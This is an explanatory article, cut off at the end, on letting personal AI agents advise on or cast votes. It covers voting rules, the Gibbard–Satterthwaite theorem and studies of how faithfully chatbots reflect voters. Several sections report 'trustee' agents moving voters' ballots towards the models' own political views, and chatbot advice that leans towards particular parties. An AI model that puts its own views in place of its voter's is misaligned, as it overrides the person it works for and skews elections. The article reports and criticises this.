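# Delegating ballots and votes to personal AI agents

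## Voting rules, sincere ballots and what a voter can hand to an agent

A voting agent is an AI system that recommends, fills in or casts votes for one voter. The voter may be a citizen in an election, a shareholder voting on company resolutions, or a member of a hiring committee. Voters have long taken advice, and shareholders have long let other people vote for them. AI agents give voters a cheap adviser that can learn their individual views and apply them to every item on every ballot, including the items most people skip.

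How much this matters depends on how good the agents are and on the voting rule, the procedure that turns ballots into a result. An agent that fills in ballots has to deal with differences between rules in what voters must write down and in how often a voter does better by writing something untrue.

### Five voting rules

Plurality is the simplest and most widely used voting rule. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The ballot does not record second choices, so plurality can elect a candidate who would lose a head-to-head vote against every rival. Jean-Charles de Borda noticed this in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

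Under approval voting each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

In ranked-choice voting, each voter ranks the candidates. A candidate ranked first on a majority of ballots wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, transfer each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, and repeat until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. American election offices call this procedure ranked-choice voting, while theorists call it instant runoff and often use "ranked-choice" for any rule based on rankings.

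Pairwise-majority rules use the same rankings to compare candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a one-to-one majority vote, and a Condorcet rule elects that candidate if there is one. Sometimes there isn't, because the majorities form a cycle. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A Condorcet rule therefore needs a fallback for these cases. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, which in Oakland is Hutchinson.

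Majority preferences rarely form a circle in large elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only about 74% of 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service. Those polls tended to have many options and few voters, so a committee working through a long shortlist should probably expect circles more often than a city does.

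Quadratic voting, which the economist E. Glen Weyl developed, is meant to measure how strongly people feel. Voters buy votes, and v votes on an issue cost v². In Weyl's version they pay money, $25 for five votes, and later share the money collected. Other versions give everyone the same budget of voice credits. The first vote costs one credit, the second three more and the third five more, so only people who care a good deal keep buying. If 60 voters mildly favour a proposal and buy one vote each, while 40 opponents care more and buy two each, the proposal fails by 80 votes to 60.

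### One electorate, three winners

A sincere ballot reports the voter's true preferences in the form the rule asks for. Take 100 voters and three candidates, with these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, A wins with 40 votes to C's 35 and B's 25, even though 60 of the 100 voters rank A last.

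Under ranked-choice voting, nobody has a majority of first places, so B drops out for having the fewest, 25. All 25 ballots move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

A pairwise count produces a third winner, B, who beats A by 60 to 40 because C's supporters prefer B to A, and beats C by 65 to 35 because A's supporters prefer B to C. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, even though ranked-choice voting eliminates B first.

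Approval voting has no single sincere result here, because a voter can honestly approve one candidate or two. If everyone approves only their favourite, A wins with 40. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with 100. If B's supporters also approve C and everyone else approves only their favourite, C wins with 60. All of these ballots are sincere, since no voter approves a candidate while leaving out one they like better. Theorists have argued for decades over whether this flexibility is a virtue. It is a practical problem for an agent that knows only the voter's ranking, because the agent still has to choose how many candidates to approve, and enough such choices would decide the election.

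The rankings determine even less about the result under quadratic voting, because the count depends on how many credits each voter would spend for or against a candidate, and a ranking does not include that.

Something close to this example happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. After the two weakest candidates were eliminated, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,297 first-place votes, the Progressive Bob Kiss 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,554, according to *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021). Wright would have won under plurality, but Kiss won the ranked-choice count. Montroll would have beaten either of them in a two-way race, Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. The city's voters later repealed ranked-choice voting.

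Burlington is unusual, though. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 American ranked-choice elections in which no candidate started with a majority, and finds that most of the rule's known flaws seldom appeared. Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022 was another exception. Ranked-choice voting eliminated the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich, but there plurality would also have elected the ranked-choice winner, Mary Peltola. The 100-voter example is therefore a hard case, useful because the rules disagree on it. In all these counts, researchers have to treat the ballots as true preferences, because the data would not show whether some voters had already given up on a favourite and ranked somebody else first.

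### Strategic ballots

A strategic ballot is one that a voter chooses for its effect on the result. B's supporters have a good reason to consider one under plurality, because their favourite is running third and the candidate they like least is ahead. If six of the 25 vote for C, C wins by 41 to 40, and those six get their second choice instead of their last. The six votes are pivotal, meaning together they change the result. Many Americans faced the same choice in 2000, when some supporters of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore.

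A voting rule is manipulable if some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, and strategy-proof otherwise. Plurality voting is manipulable.

A strategic ballot can also be truthful. Under plurality, A's supporters can do no better than vote for A, so the strategic and sincere voters among them cast the same ballot. This makes strategic voting hard to detect from ballots alone, whether a person or a program filled them in.

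### From proxies to voting avatars

People delegated their votes long before AI. In proxy voting, one voter authorises another to vote in their place. Liquid democracy, a more recent variant, also lets the proxy pass the votes on. In both cases, the proxy is a person with their own opinions.

*Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) proposes giving each citizen a "voting avatar", an autonomous agent that debates and votes on that citizen's behalf. Umberto Grandi, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, was responding to disappointing turnout in online direct democracy. When Madrid let its residents vote electronically on renovating one of its main squares, 8% of those eligible took part. Because each avatar acts for one person, the proposal differs from an older idea, used in Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", of one central machine that works out what the public wants.

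The paper explains the avatar through a short story. Sylvia receives a political agenda every morning and usually ignores it. The avatar has already searched for opinions, consulted other avatars and prepared votes. It has learned from the votes Sylvia casts directly each month, from emails and social media, and from conversations about its mistakes. It once suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars because Sylvia had read some dubious pages out of curiosity, and the two spent five minutes correcting the mistake. A yellow warning appears when a planned vote conflicts with Sylvia's earlier positions. Sylvia leaves the "strategic voting" button unchecked, as most of Sylvia's friends say they do.

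Grandi also listed the difficulties: representing a person's views, protecting the data, preventing vote buying, and getting the avatar to explain itself. Language models have since made the first look easier to solve, and the proposals have multiplied. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) describes a "democratic swarm" in which every citizen's agent reads and votes on every piece of legislation. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, are more cautious. Their proxy would ask the voter first unless the voter's past behaviour made the answer clear, and they call giving it full authority to vote far more speculative than having it advise. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested that personal agents replace human delegates in online organisations that put thousands of technical proposals to their members, according to *Personal AI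 Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*. Buterin thinks the problem is that members are short of attention, and most of these schemes make a similar assumption.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, give the idea its most explicit form, for people who own shares through a fund. For each investor i, a language model estimates π_i, the probability that the investor would support a given proposal, from what the investor has told it. The fund multiplies this by v_i, the investor's share of the money in the fund, and adds up the products:

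$$\text{estimated support} = \sum_i v_i \, \pi_i$$

They leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. If 100 equal investors each have a 0.55 probability of a yes, total support is 55% without rounding and 100% with it.

Some philosophers object even to agents that work well. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) accepts that faithful agents could bring some of the benefits of participatory democracy with very little effort, but argues that people don't develop civic virtue by handing politics to a machine. It also doubts that an electorate of agents would keep whatever advantage large groups of people have in reaching correct decisions. These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of delegation than others, because a voter can delegate a little or nearly everything.

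### Four degrees of delegation

The least a voter can delegate to an agent is reading the ballot materials. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* notes that California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions and an official guide of 128 pages. An agent can explain such a ballot in a page and answer questions about it. The voter still picks a side, but a summary that omits the best argument against a measure influences that choice.

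An agent that recommends a vote goes a step further by naming a candidate or a yes or no vote. Voting-advice sites such as Stemwijzer in the Netherlands and Vote Match in Britain helped voters work out their choices well before chatbots, and Grandi suggested them as a starting point for avatars. Voters can ignore the recommendation, and they must still cast the vote themselves.

An agent can also fill in a ballot that the voter then approves. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a range of AI assistance that runs from summaries of party programmes to approved choices of this sort, based on a voter's preferences and past votes. *Generative AI voting* (2024) predicts that personal assistants will connect to digital voting platforms, and cites Estonia, which has had electronic voting since 2005. Approval is a real check only if the voter reviews the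 choices, which is easier with three items on the ballot than with eighty, when the voter may approve them all with one click.

The furthest step is to let the agent cast votes under a standing instruction, which the voter gives once and which applies to future votes until the voter withdraws it. The instruction can be narrow ("oppose every pay rise for directors") or broad ("vote the way I would"). Standing instructions don't require AI. Some fund companies let small investors choose a ready-made voting policy for their shares, and *Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting* proposes letting citizens register a default party vote that would count whenever they didn't cast a ballot. An AI agent can also learn a voter's views indirectly. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, Frazier imagines a state that builds each citizen an AI clone from social media profiles, tax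 returns and streaming accounts, and offers to let the clone fill in the ballot. If the citizen never looks at that ballot, approving it amounts to giving a standing instruction, even if nobody calls it one.

A voter can catch mistakes in a recommendation or a draft ballot before the vote, but under a standing instruction may catch them only afterwards or never. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe Habermolt, a platform meant to let users correct mistakes afterwards. Agents interview their users, join online deliberations on a schedule and rank draft statements for them. A user who disagrees can edit what the agent did, and the platform recalculates the outcome at once. Elections and company meetings do not reopen their counts in this way. Even on Habermolt, getting users to come back and check their agents' work proved at least as hard as representing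 them.

Today, voters who delegate to AI commonly ask it for advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes midterm voters who ask AI to research their ballot and even to choose for them, and Free Systems gives an estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice. Voters in public elections still have to cast their own ballots, but share voting is already partly automated. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its human proxy advisors, the firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares, with its own AI system.

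### Reporting preferences or getting a result

Sylvia's button represents a separate choice, whether to tell an agent to report the voter's preferences or to get the voter the best result it can. Voters face this choice at every degree of delegation except perhaps plain explanation.

In a plurality election with 100 voters, 25 support B. An agent told to report the preferences of one of those 25 votes for B whatever the polls show. An agent told to get the best result for the same voter needs a forecast of the other 99 ballots. If the forecast is 40 for A, 35 for C and 24 for B, it votes for C, because B looks likely to lose and the voter prefers C to A. For one of A's supporters, the two agents would both vote for A. The first agent needs to know only its voter's preferences, while the second also needs to know the voting rule and how the rest of the electorate is likely to vote. If the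 other voters have agents too, it needs to predict their votes as well.

Someone who asks a chatbot "how should I vote?" has probably not noticed that this could mean either "which candidate do I prefer?" or "which vote would get me the best result?" A chatbot that only makes recommendations can answer either question, so "vote for B" and "vote for C" are both defensible answers to the same person.

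A third possible instruction is to vote as an investor would with far more time and knowledge. Fulay and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually do this, an idea they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of extrapolated volition. Such an agent would sometimes deliberately vote differently from how the investor would really have voted. This makes the agent harder to evaluate, because the obvious measure is fidelity, or how often an agent's vote matches the one its voter would have cast, and fidelity counts every such improvement as an error.

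## How closely an agent's ballot matches its voter's wishes

A voter who would reject a school bond today might support it after spending an evening reading the school budget, so how faithful an agent is depends on which vote is treated as the voter's wish. Researchers nearly always use today's vote, because they can observe it without first getting people to study the issue.

Researchers nearly always measure a voter's wishes by how the person votes today, because they can observe that. To observe how someone would vote after studying the issues, they would have to get that person to study them first.

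### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists long ago debated whether human representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or trustees, who vote for what they judge best for their constituents. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Developers can build an AI agent either way, and Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much the choice matters.

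GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each person on ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Every policy also appeared in reversed wording.

The delegate prompt asked how the person would vote. The trustee prompt didn't ask for a vote at all. It asked the model to score, from 0 to 100, how good a yes and a no would be for the person in the short term and in the long term. The researchers combined the scores for each option:

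$$U = \alpha \, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha) \, u_{\text{long}}$$

Here α is the weight on the short term, and the vote goes to the option with the higher U. Another version of the prompt split the next 30 years into six periods and discounted the later ones.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican arts manager who cares for elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. With those scores, no wins if α, the weight on the short term, is above one half and yes wins if it is below, but nobody asked Maria what α should be.

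The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes as a delegate agreed with its own view for 57% of the profiles. When it acted as a trustee with most of the weight on the long term, agreement rose to 72%. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 63% to 83%. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the change came from Republican and lower-income profiles. Agreement with the models' own views on contested policies rose from 19% to 62% among Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats.

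On the policies with an expert consensus, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of trustees. But the models' own views already matched the experts' on nearly all of these policies, so a model that simply moved towards its own opinion would produce the same shift. A test to separate the two explanations would need issues on which the experts are right and the model's first answer is wrong.

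The 100 voters are invented, so nobody can ask them whether the delegate predicted them correctly or whether they would have welcomed the trustee. The four models are also old by now, but newer ones may not shift less, since the two larger models shifted more than the two smaller ones.

### Predicting real ballots

*Generative AI voting*, published in EPJ Data Science in February 2026, compares real voters' ballots with ballots that language models filled in using those voters' survey answers. The American data cover 17,010 people who chose between two parties in 2012, 2016 or 2020. The other data come from Aarau in Switzerland, where residents voted in 2023 on how to spend a public budget. In a survey beforehand, 3,314 residents chose among five hypothetical projects. In the real vote, each voter spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects, and the researchers had survey answers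 for 505 of these voters.

They scored each ballot by checking, for every pair of options where the voter preferred one to the other, whether the agent's ballot had the same preference. On a single-choice ballot, this means checking whether the agent picked the same option as the voter. The last column below shows the score for random picking on such a ballot.

| Vote | Options | Average match with the voter | Random pick, single choice |
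|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28% | 20% |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 5.7% | 3% |

Random picking scores even higher on ballots that allow several choices, and the Aarau averages include such ballots. The agents there appear to have done little better than guessing. The American figure is much better, but the models were given each voter's party and ideology, so much of the task was predicting that people would vote for their own party. Even with that information, they got nearly one voter in six wrong.

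Newer models would probably do better than the six in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it's less clear how much better. A neural network that the researchers trained on the same survey answers scored only 1.7% higher than the language models, which suggests that the answers did not contain enough information about the voters. Specific answers were the most useful. Removing the residents' stated preferences about types of project reduced the match by 18.1%, while removing their political interests reduced it by only 3.5%.

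The agents were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked for the same voter's choice on different ballot formats, the language models they report on were consistent 71% to 76% of the time, against 97.1% for humans. The human figure overstates people's consistency, because in the real vote the researchers derived the simpler ballots from the voters' own points. But *LLM Voting* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with human participants in a budgeting experiment, had already found that the two differed in how consistent they were across voting methods and in how many projects they approved. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that the models' choices were also more uniform. Because agents can be inconsistent across formats, a city that changes its ballot format might get different preferences from its residents' agents even if no resident has changed their mind.

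These poor ballots still often produced roughly the right winners, though how often depended on the rule for choosing projects. The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter supported. With 100 voters and $10,000, each voter controls $100, so ten supporters can fund a $1,000 project whatever the other ninety want.

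Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, Phragmén's, the agents' winners matched the human winners 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares elects more projects, which makes a match easier, but the proportional rules kept a lead of 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. *Generative AI voting* attributes this lead to cheap projects, which need so few supporters that they still win despite many wrong ballots. In Aarau, 84% of the equal-shares winners stayed the same even with 80% of the voters missing.

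The researchers take this as good news for people whose agents vote when they would otherwise abstain. It is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because a rule that picks most of the same winners when four in five voters abstain will also do so with almost any set of ballots, including ballots from agents that have badly misread their voters.

### Chatbots as advisers in real elections

A week before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, asked for voting advice, and compared the answers with those of two established questionnaire sites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

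Every party had the same number of profiles, yet the chatbots' top choice was either Geert Wilders's PVV, on the right, or GroenLinks-PvdA, on the left, more than 56% of the time, and over 80% of the time for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB first, even for profiles that exactly matched those parties' views. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side had "sucked up" the votes in its corner. The chatbots could apparently tell left from right, but had trouble distinguishing neighbouring parties.

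Danish researchers ran a similar test in February and March 2026, building fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper questionnaire. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, while some models never put the Conservatives or Venstre first. The models' own answers to political questions placed them in the centre or on the left, but Liberal Alliance is on the right. A chatbot's answers to such questions are therefore a poor guide to which parties its advice will favour.

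Both tests measure agreement on policy, which is not quite the same as matching the voter's wishes. A voter may agree with a party on 25 of 30 questions and still refuse to vote for its leader. A chatbot that recommended another party to this voter would score lower on the Dutch test, even if it predicted the vote correctly.

The tests also made the chatbots choose, which ChatGPT rarely does in ordinary use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) gives preliminary results from a Princeton study in which 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. Each person asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on. Memory moved the answers towards the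 user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which is a small effect. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's job. An agent that predicts votes should use what it has learned about its voter, but an adviser that leans the same way as its user is a poor choice for someone who wants to test an opinion.

In an NPR test, four out of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

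An agent that understands its voter perfectly could also recommend someone the voter can't vote for, because it has the wrong ballot. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested six chatbots for the Washington Post with addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name the voter's congressional district, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

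### Finding out what the voter wants

An agent can learn a voter's preferences from a questionnaire, from an interview or from the voter's past behaviour.

Questionnaires are quick, and anyone can check how they reach a result. StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask about 30 questions, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat asks 38. But voters have to understand the questions. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who meet ten unfamiliar concepts in Wahl-O-Mat end up clicking at random. A chatbot can explain the terms, and Zhu's team found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards.

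An interview can cover preferences that a questionnaire leaves out. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, through a conversation with ChatGPT about the midterm ballot. Johnson usually votes Republican, but if the Republican candidate is from the Make America Great Again movement, he votes for a Democrat or a third party. A fixed questionnaire has no obvious place for a rule like that. But the discussion took hours, and Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

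An agent's interview questions also influence the voter's answers. On Habermolt, whose agents interview their users, one debate was about banning social media for children under 15. Low and Duys point out that a parent will lean towards a ban after a question about children's mental health, but against it after a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This complicates any measure of fidelity, because if the agent's choice of questions helps shape what the voter wants, a vote that perfectly matches the interview may only reflect the agent's influence.

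Inferring a voter's wishes from past behaviour takes the least time, because the voter answers no new questions, but it reduces their privacy. Ballots in public elections are secret, so an agent usually has to work from what its voter reports, or from emails and old conversations. It will also tend to repeat old habits, including ones the voter has dropped. The American and Swiss results suggest that general information about a person is very useful for predicting their choice between two parties, but much less so for predicting their choices from a list of 33 local projects. Unfortunately, voters most want help with the obscure items. Several of the people who spoke to NPR used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage.

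Whichever method an agent uses, it will make mistakes that only the voter can correct. Habermolt's developers struggled to get users to come back and check their agents' positions, so they tried emailing each user the position they were most likely to disagree with. Low and Duys warn that without corrections, an agent ends up reflecting the company that built its underlying model. Users also had little reason to object to the group decisions, because the ranking favoured bland statements that nobody minded but that may not have been much use to anyone.

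### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Average fidelity doesn't measure which candidates receive an agent's wrong votes. In the plurality election from the previous section, A has 40 supporters, C has 35 and B has 25. Suppose every voter's agent votes correctly 90% of the time, and its wrong votes are equally likely to go to either of the other candidates. On average, A gets 39 votes, C gets 34.75 and B gets 26.25. A loses some votes but gains others, and A's expected lead over C shrinks only from 5 to 4.25.

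If all the wrong votes go to C, agents vote for C on behalf of a tenth of A's supporters and a tenth of B's, but always vote correctly for C's supporters. The averages become 41.5 for C, 36 for A and 22.5 for B, so C wins, even though these agents match their voters 93.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the unbiased ones.

The contrast is sharper in a larger electorate. With 100 voters and the unbiased agents, A would lose its lead over C by chance about one time in five. With a million voters in the same proportions, the unbiased agents would give A an expected lead of 42,500 votes, and chance would typically change it by fewer than 500. The biased agents would elect C almost every time. More voters help only when the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful if many of the voters use the same model.

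Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found this combination of good averages and lopsided errors among real voters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. Following the advice would have given most respondents a party closer to their views. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that measures how far each party is from the voter, with extra weight on the issues the voter cares about. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with left-wing economic programmes, which would have received almost no votes if everyone in the sample had followed the advice.

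## Whether agents make strategic voting easier

An agent that has learned its voter's preferences perfectly may still serve the voter better by misreporting them, as it would for some of B's supporters under plurality. A theorem from the 1970s shows that nearly every voting rule has cases like this. The effect of voting agents depends mostly on how often these cases come up and how hard they are to spot, which the theorem doesn't show.

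### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently, in 1973 and 1975. It covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick exactly one winner, without using chance. Write f for the rule, σ for everybody's true rankings, and σ′ for the same rankings except that voter i submits a different one. The rule is manipulable if, for some σ, σ′ and i,

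$$f(\sigma') \succ_i f(\sigma)$$

which means that voter i truly prefers the result of the false ballot. As Mossel and Rácz (2011) state it in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, the theorem is that f is manipulable whenever at least three candidates can win and the result depends on more than one voter's ballot.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives a small example using the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. One voter ranks them P, Q, R, S and the other R, P, S, Q, so P wins with 5 points to R's 4. If the second voter submits R, S, Q, P instead, P drops to 3 points and R wins.

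The theorem does not apply when only two results are possible. Majority voting between two candidates is strategy-proof, so an agent that votes on a single yes-or-no proposition gains nothing by misreporting. Gibbard also proved a broader result that covers ballots that aren't rankings, such as approval ballots. With three or more possible winners and no dictator, voters sometimes need to know about other people's ballots to choose their own best one. Rules that use chance can be strategy-proof, but they are not attractive. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) sets out Gibbard's 1977 result on such rules with three or more candidates. If the rule is strategy-proof and never elects someone whom every voter likes less than another candidate, it must amount to picking a dictator by lottery. In the 100-voter example, drawing one ballot at random would elect A 40% of the time, C 35% and B 25%.

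*CSC304 L15*, a set of lecture slides by Shah, proves the theorem for two voters. It assumes a strategy-proof rule under which every candidate can win. If A wins, and one voter then submits a new ranking that keeps A above everyone it was above before, A must still win. Suppose another candidate, X, won instead. The old ranking must have A above X, because otherwise a voter who truly held it would gain by submitting the new one. The new ranking then also has A above X, so a voter who truly held it would gain by submitting the old one, which strategy-proofness rules out. With a little more work, it follows that a candidate cannot win if both voters prefer the same rival.

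Suppose voter 1 ranks A first and B second, and voter 2 ranks B first and A second. Both prefer A and B to everyone else, so one of those two wins. Say it is A. If voter 2 moves A to the bottom, B is still above the remaining candidates on both ballots, so the winner is still A or B. It can't be B, because then voter 2 would have gained by misreporting. A therefore wins even when voter 2 ranks it last, so voter 1 can always elect A by ranking it first.

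The same argument works for other pairs. If voter 1 puts B first and voter 2 puts C first, then either voter 1 can always elect B or voter 2 can always elect C. But voter 2 can't always elect C, since voter 1 could put A first while voter 2 put C first, and both candidates would have to win. So voter 1 can always elect B and, by the same argument with B and C swapped, can always elect C, which makes voter 1 a dictator. (If B had won at the start, voter 2 would be the dictator.) The argument needs a third candidate, which is why the result doesn't hold for two-candidate elections. *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (Svensson and Reffgen, 2014) also starts with two voters and then extends the result to any number by induction.

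This shows only that one voter can gain under at least one combination of ballots. No single voter can gain in the 100-voter plurality election. If one B supporter switches to C, A still leads C by 40 to 36.

### What holds human voters back

The argument that agents will make elections easier to manipulate starts from the claim that people miss most of their opportunities to vote strategically. They don't know how others will vote, can't work out which insincere ballot would help, or don't think it is worth the trouble. An agent can easily read every poll and test every possible ballot. If agents act on what they find, elections will contain many more strategic ballots than they do now.

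People already vote strategically quite well without help when the rules are simple. Some proportional systems give no seats to a party below a threshold, such as 5% of the vote. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) notes that supporters of a party that will probably miss the threshold often vote for a safer one. An agent would add little here, because voters already understand wasted votes.

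Strategic human voters are hard to count because a strategic ballot is often the same as a sincere one. Even if all 100 voters in the example were strategic and expected B to come third, a survey that counted people who voted for someone other than their favourite would find at most B's 25 supporters.

People do worse when the rule is less familiar. The closest experiments come from matching, where a rule assigns students to schools or workers to firms from the rankings they submit. Under the "Boston" rule, each school first fills its places from the students who ranked it first. A student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find the second choice already full, which is much like wasting a vote on B. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews experiments in which many people misreported their rankings under this rule, but often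 failed to find the misreport that would have helped them most.

People also misreport their preferences under rules where lying can't help them. In the same review, only 40% to 60% of participants were truthful under one such rule, which lets people choose in random order.

Agents reduce the effort of voting strategically, but they don't affect some people's belief that they ought to vote honestly. In a big election, a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result that studying the polls isn't worth an evening, and an agent removes the need to do so. In Grandi's story, Sylvia could get strategic votes by ticking a box but chooses not to.

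### Finding a strategic ballot

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that computational difficulty might protect elections from strategic voting. A voter who couldn't work out which false ballot would help would presumably vote honestly. Two years later Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that the single transferable vote, which is ranked-choice voting when there is one seat to fill, has this kind of protection. Working out whether a voter can make a particular candidate win is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows.

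Most elections have too few candidates for computational difficulty to offer much protection against strategic voting. A voter can rank three candidates in six ways, five in 120 and ten in about 3.6 million. Given a forecast of the other ballots, a program can try every ranking and rerun the count each time. Mossel and Rácz make this point about three candidates, but a laptop can also try every ranking of ten. The protection starts to look more serious at around twenty candidates, which can be ranked in over two quintillion ways.

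A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most others. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) studied elections with at least four candidates and rules that treat all candidates alike. They showed that a voter who randomly shuffles four neighbouring candidates in a ranking will gain often enough that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". An agent could do this without understanding the rule, as long as it could check the results.

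The claim about skill is right for elections with few candidates. A language model might make mistakes reasoning through a ranked-choice count in words, but it can write a short program instead.

### How often one voter can gain

"Often enough" has a technical meaning in this literature, and it can mean very rarely indeed. The usual approach is to draw every voter's ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, and calculate the chance that some voter can gain by misreporting. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan did this for three candidates in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011). Mossel and Rácz then proved a bound for any number of candidates k and voters n:

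$$\Pr(\text{some voter can gain}) \ge \frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}$$

Here ε is the smallest share of ranking combinations on which the winner would have to change to make the rule strategy-proof. For 100 voters and three candidates, the right-hand side is below one in 10²⁵⁰. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to find the best numbers. They showed that if a rule is well away from the strategy-proof ones, its chance of manipulation can't shrink exponentially as elections grow. A committee can't use this bound to learn how often its own votes are manipulable.

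Results for particular rules are more useful. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that if voters' rankings are random, the chance that one voter can gain by voting strategically is on the order of 1/√n for n voters under plurality, Borda, ranked-choice and several Condorcet rules. Apart from a constant factor, that is one in ten for 100 voters and one in a thousand for a million. These figures are probably too high for most public elections, because random rankings produce close races far more often than usual, but the chance is still high enough to matter in a committee of ten.

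### What an agent has to know

All these calculations assume the manipulator knows everyone else's ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested manipulation with less information. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. The networks were much smaller and simpler than language models. Each one received the voter's own preferences and one kind of information about the electorate, then chose a ranking to submit. Everyone else voted sincerely.

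The six kinds of information were:

- the number of first choices for each candidate
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- who beats whom in one-to-one votes
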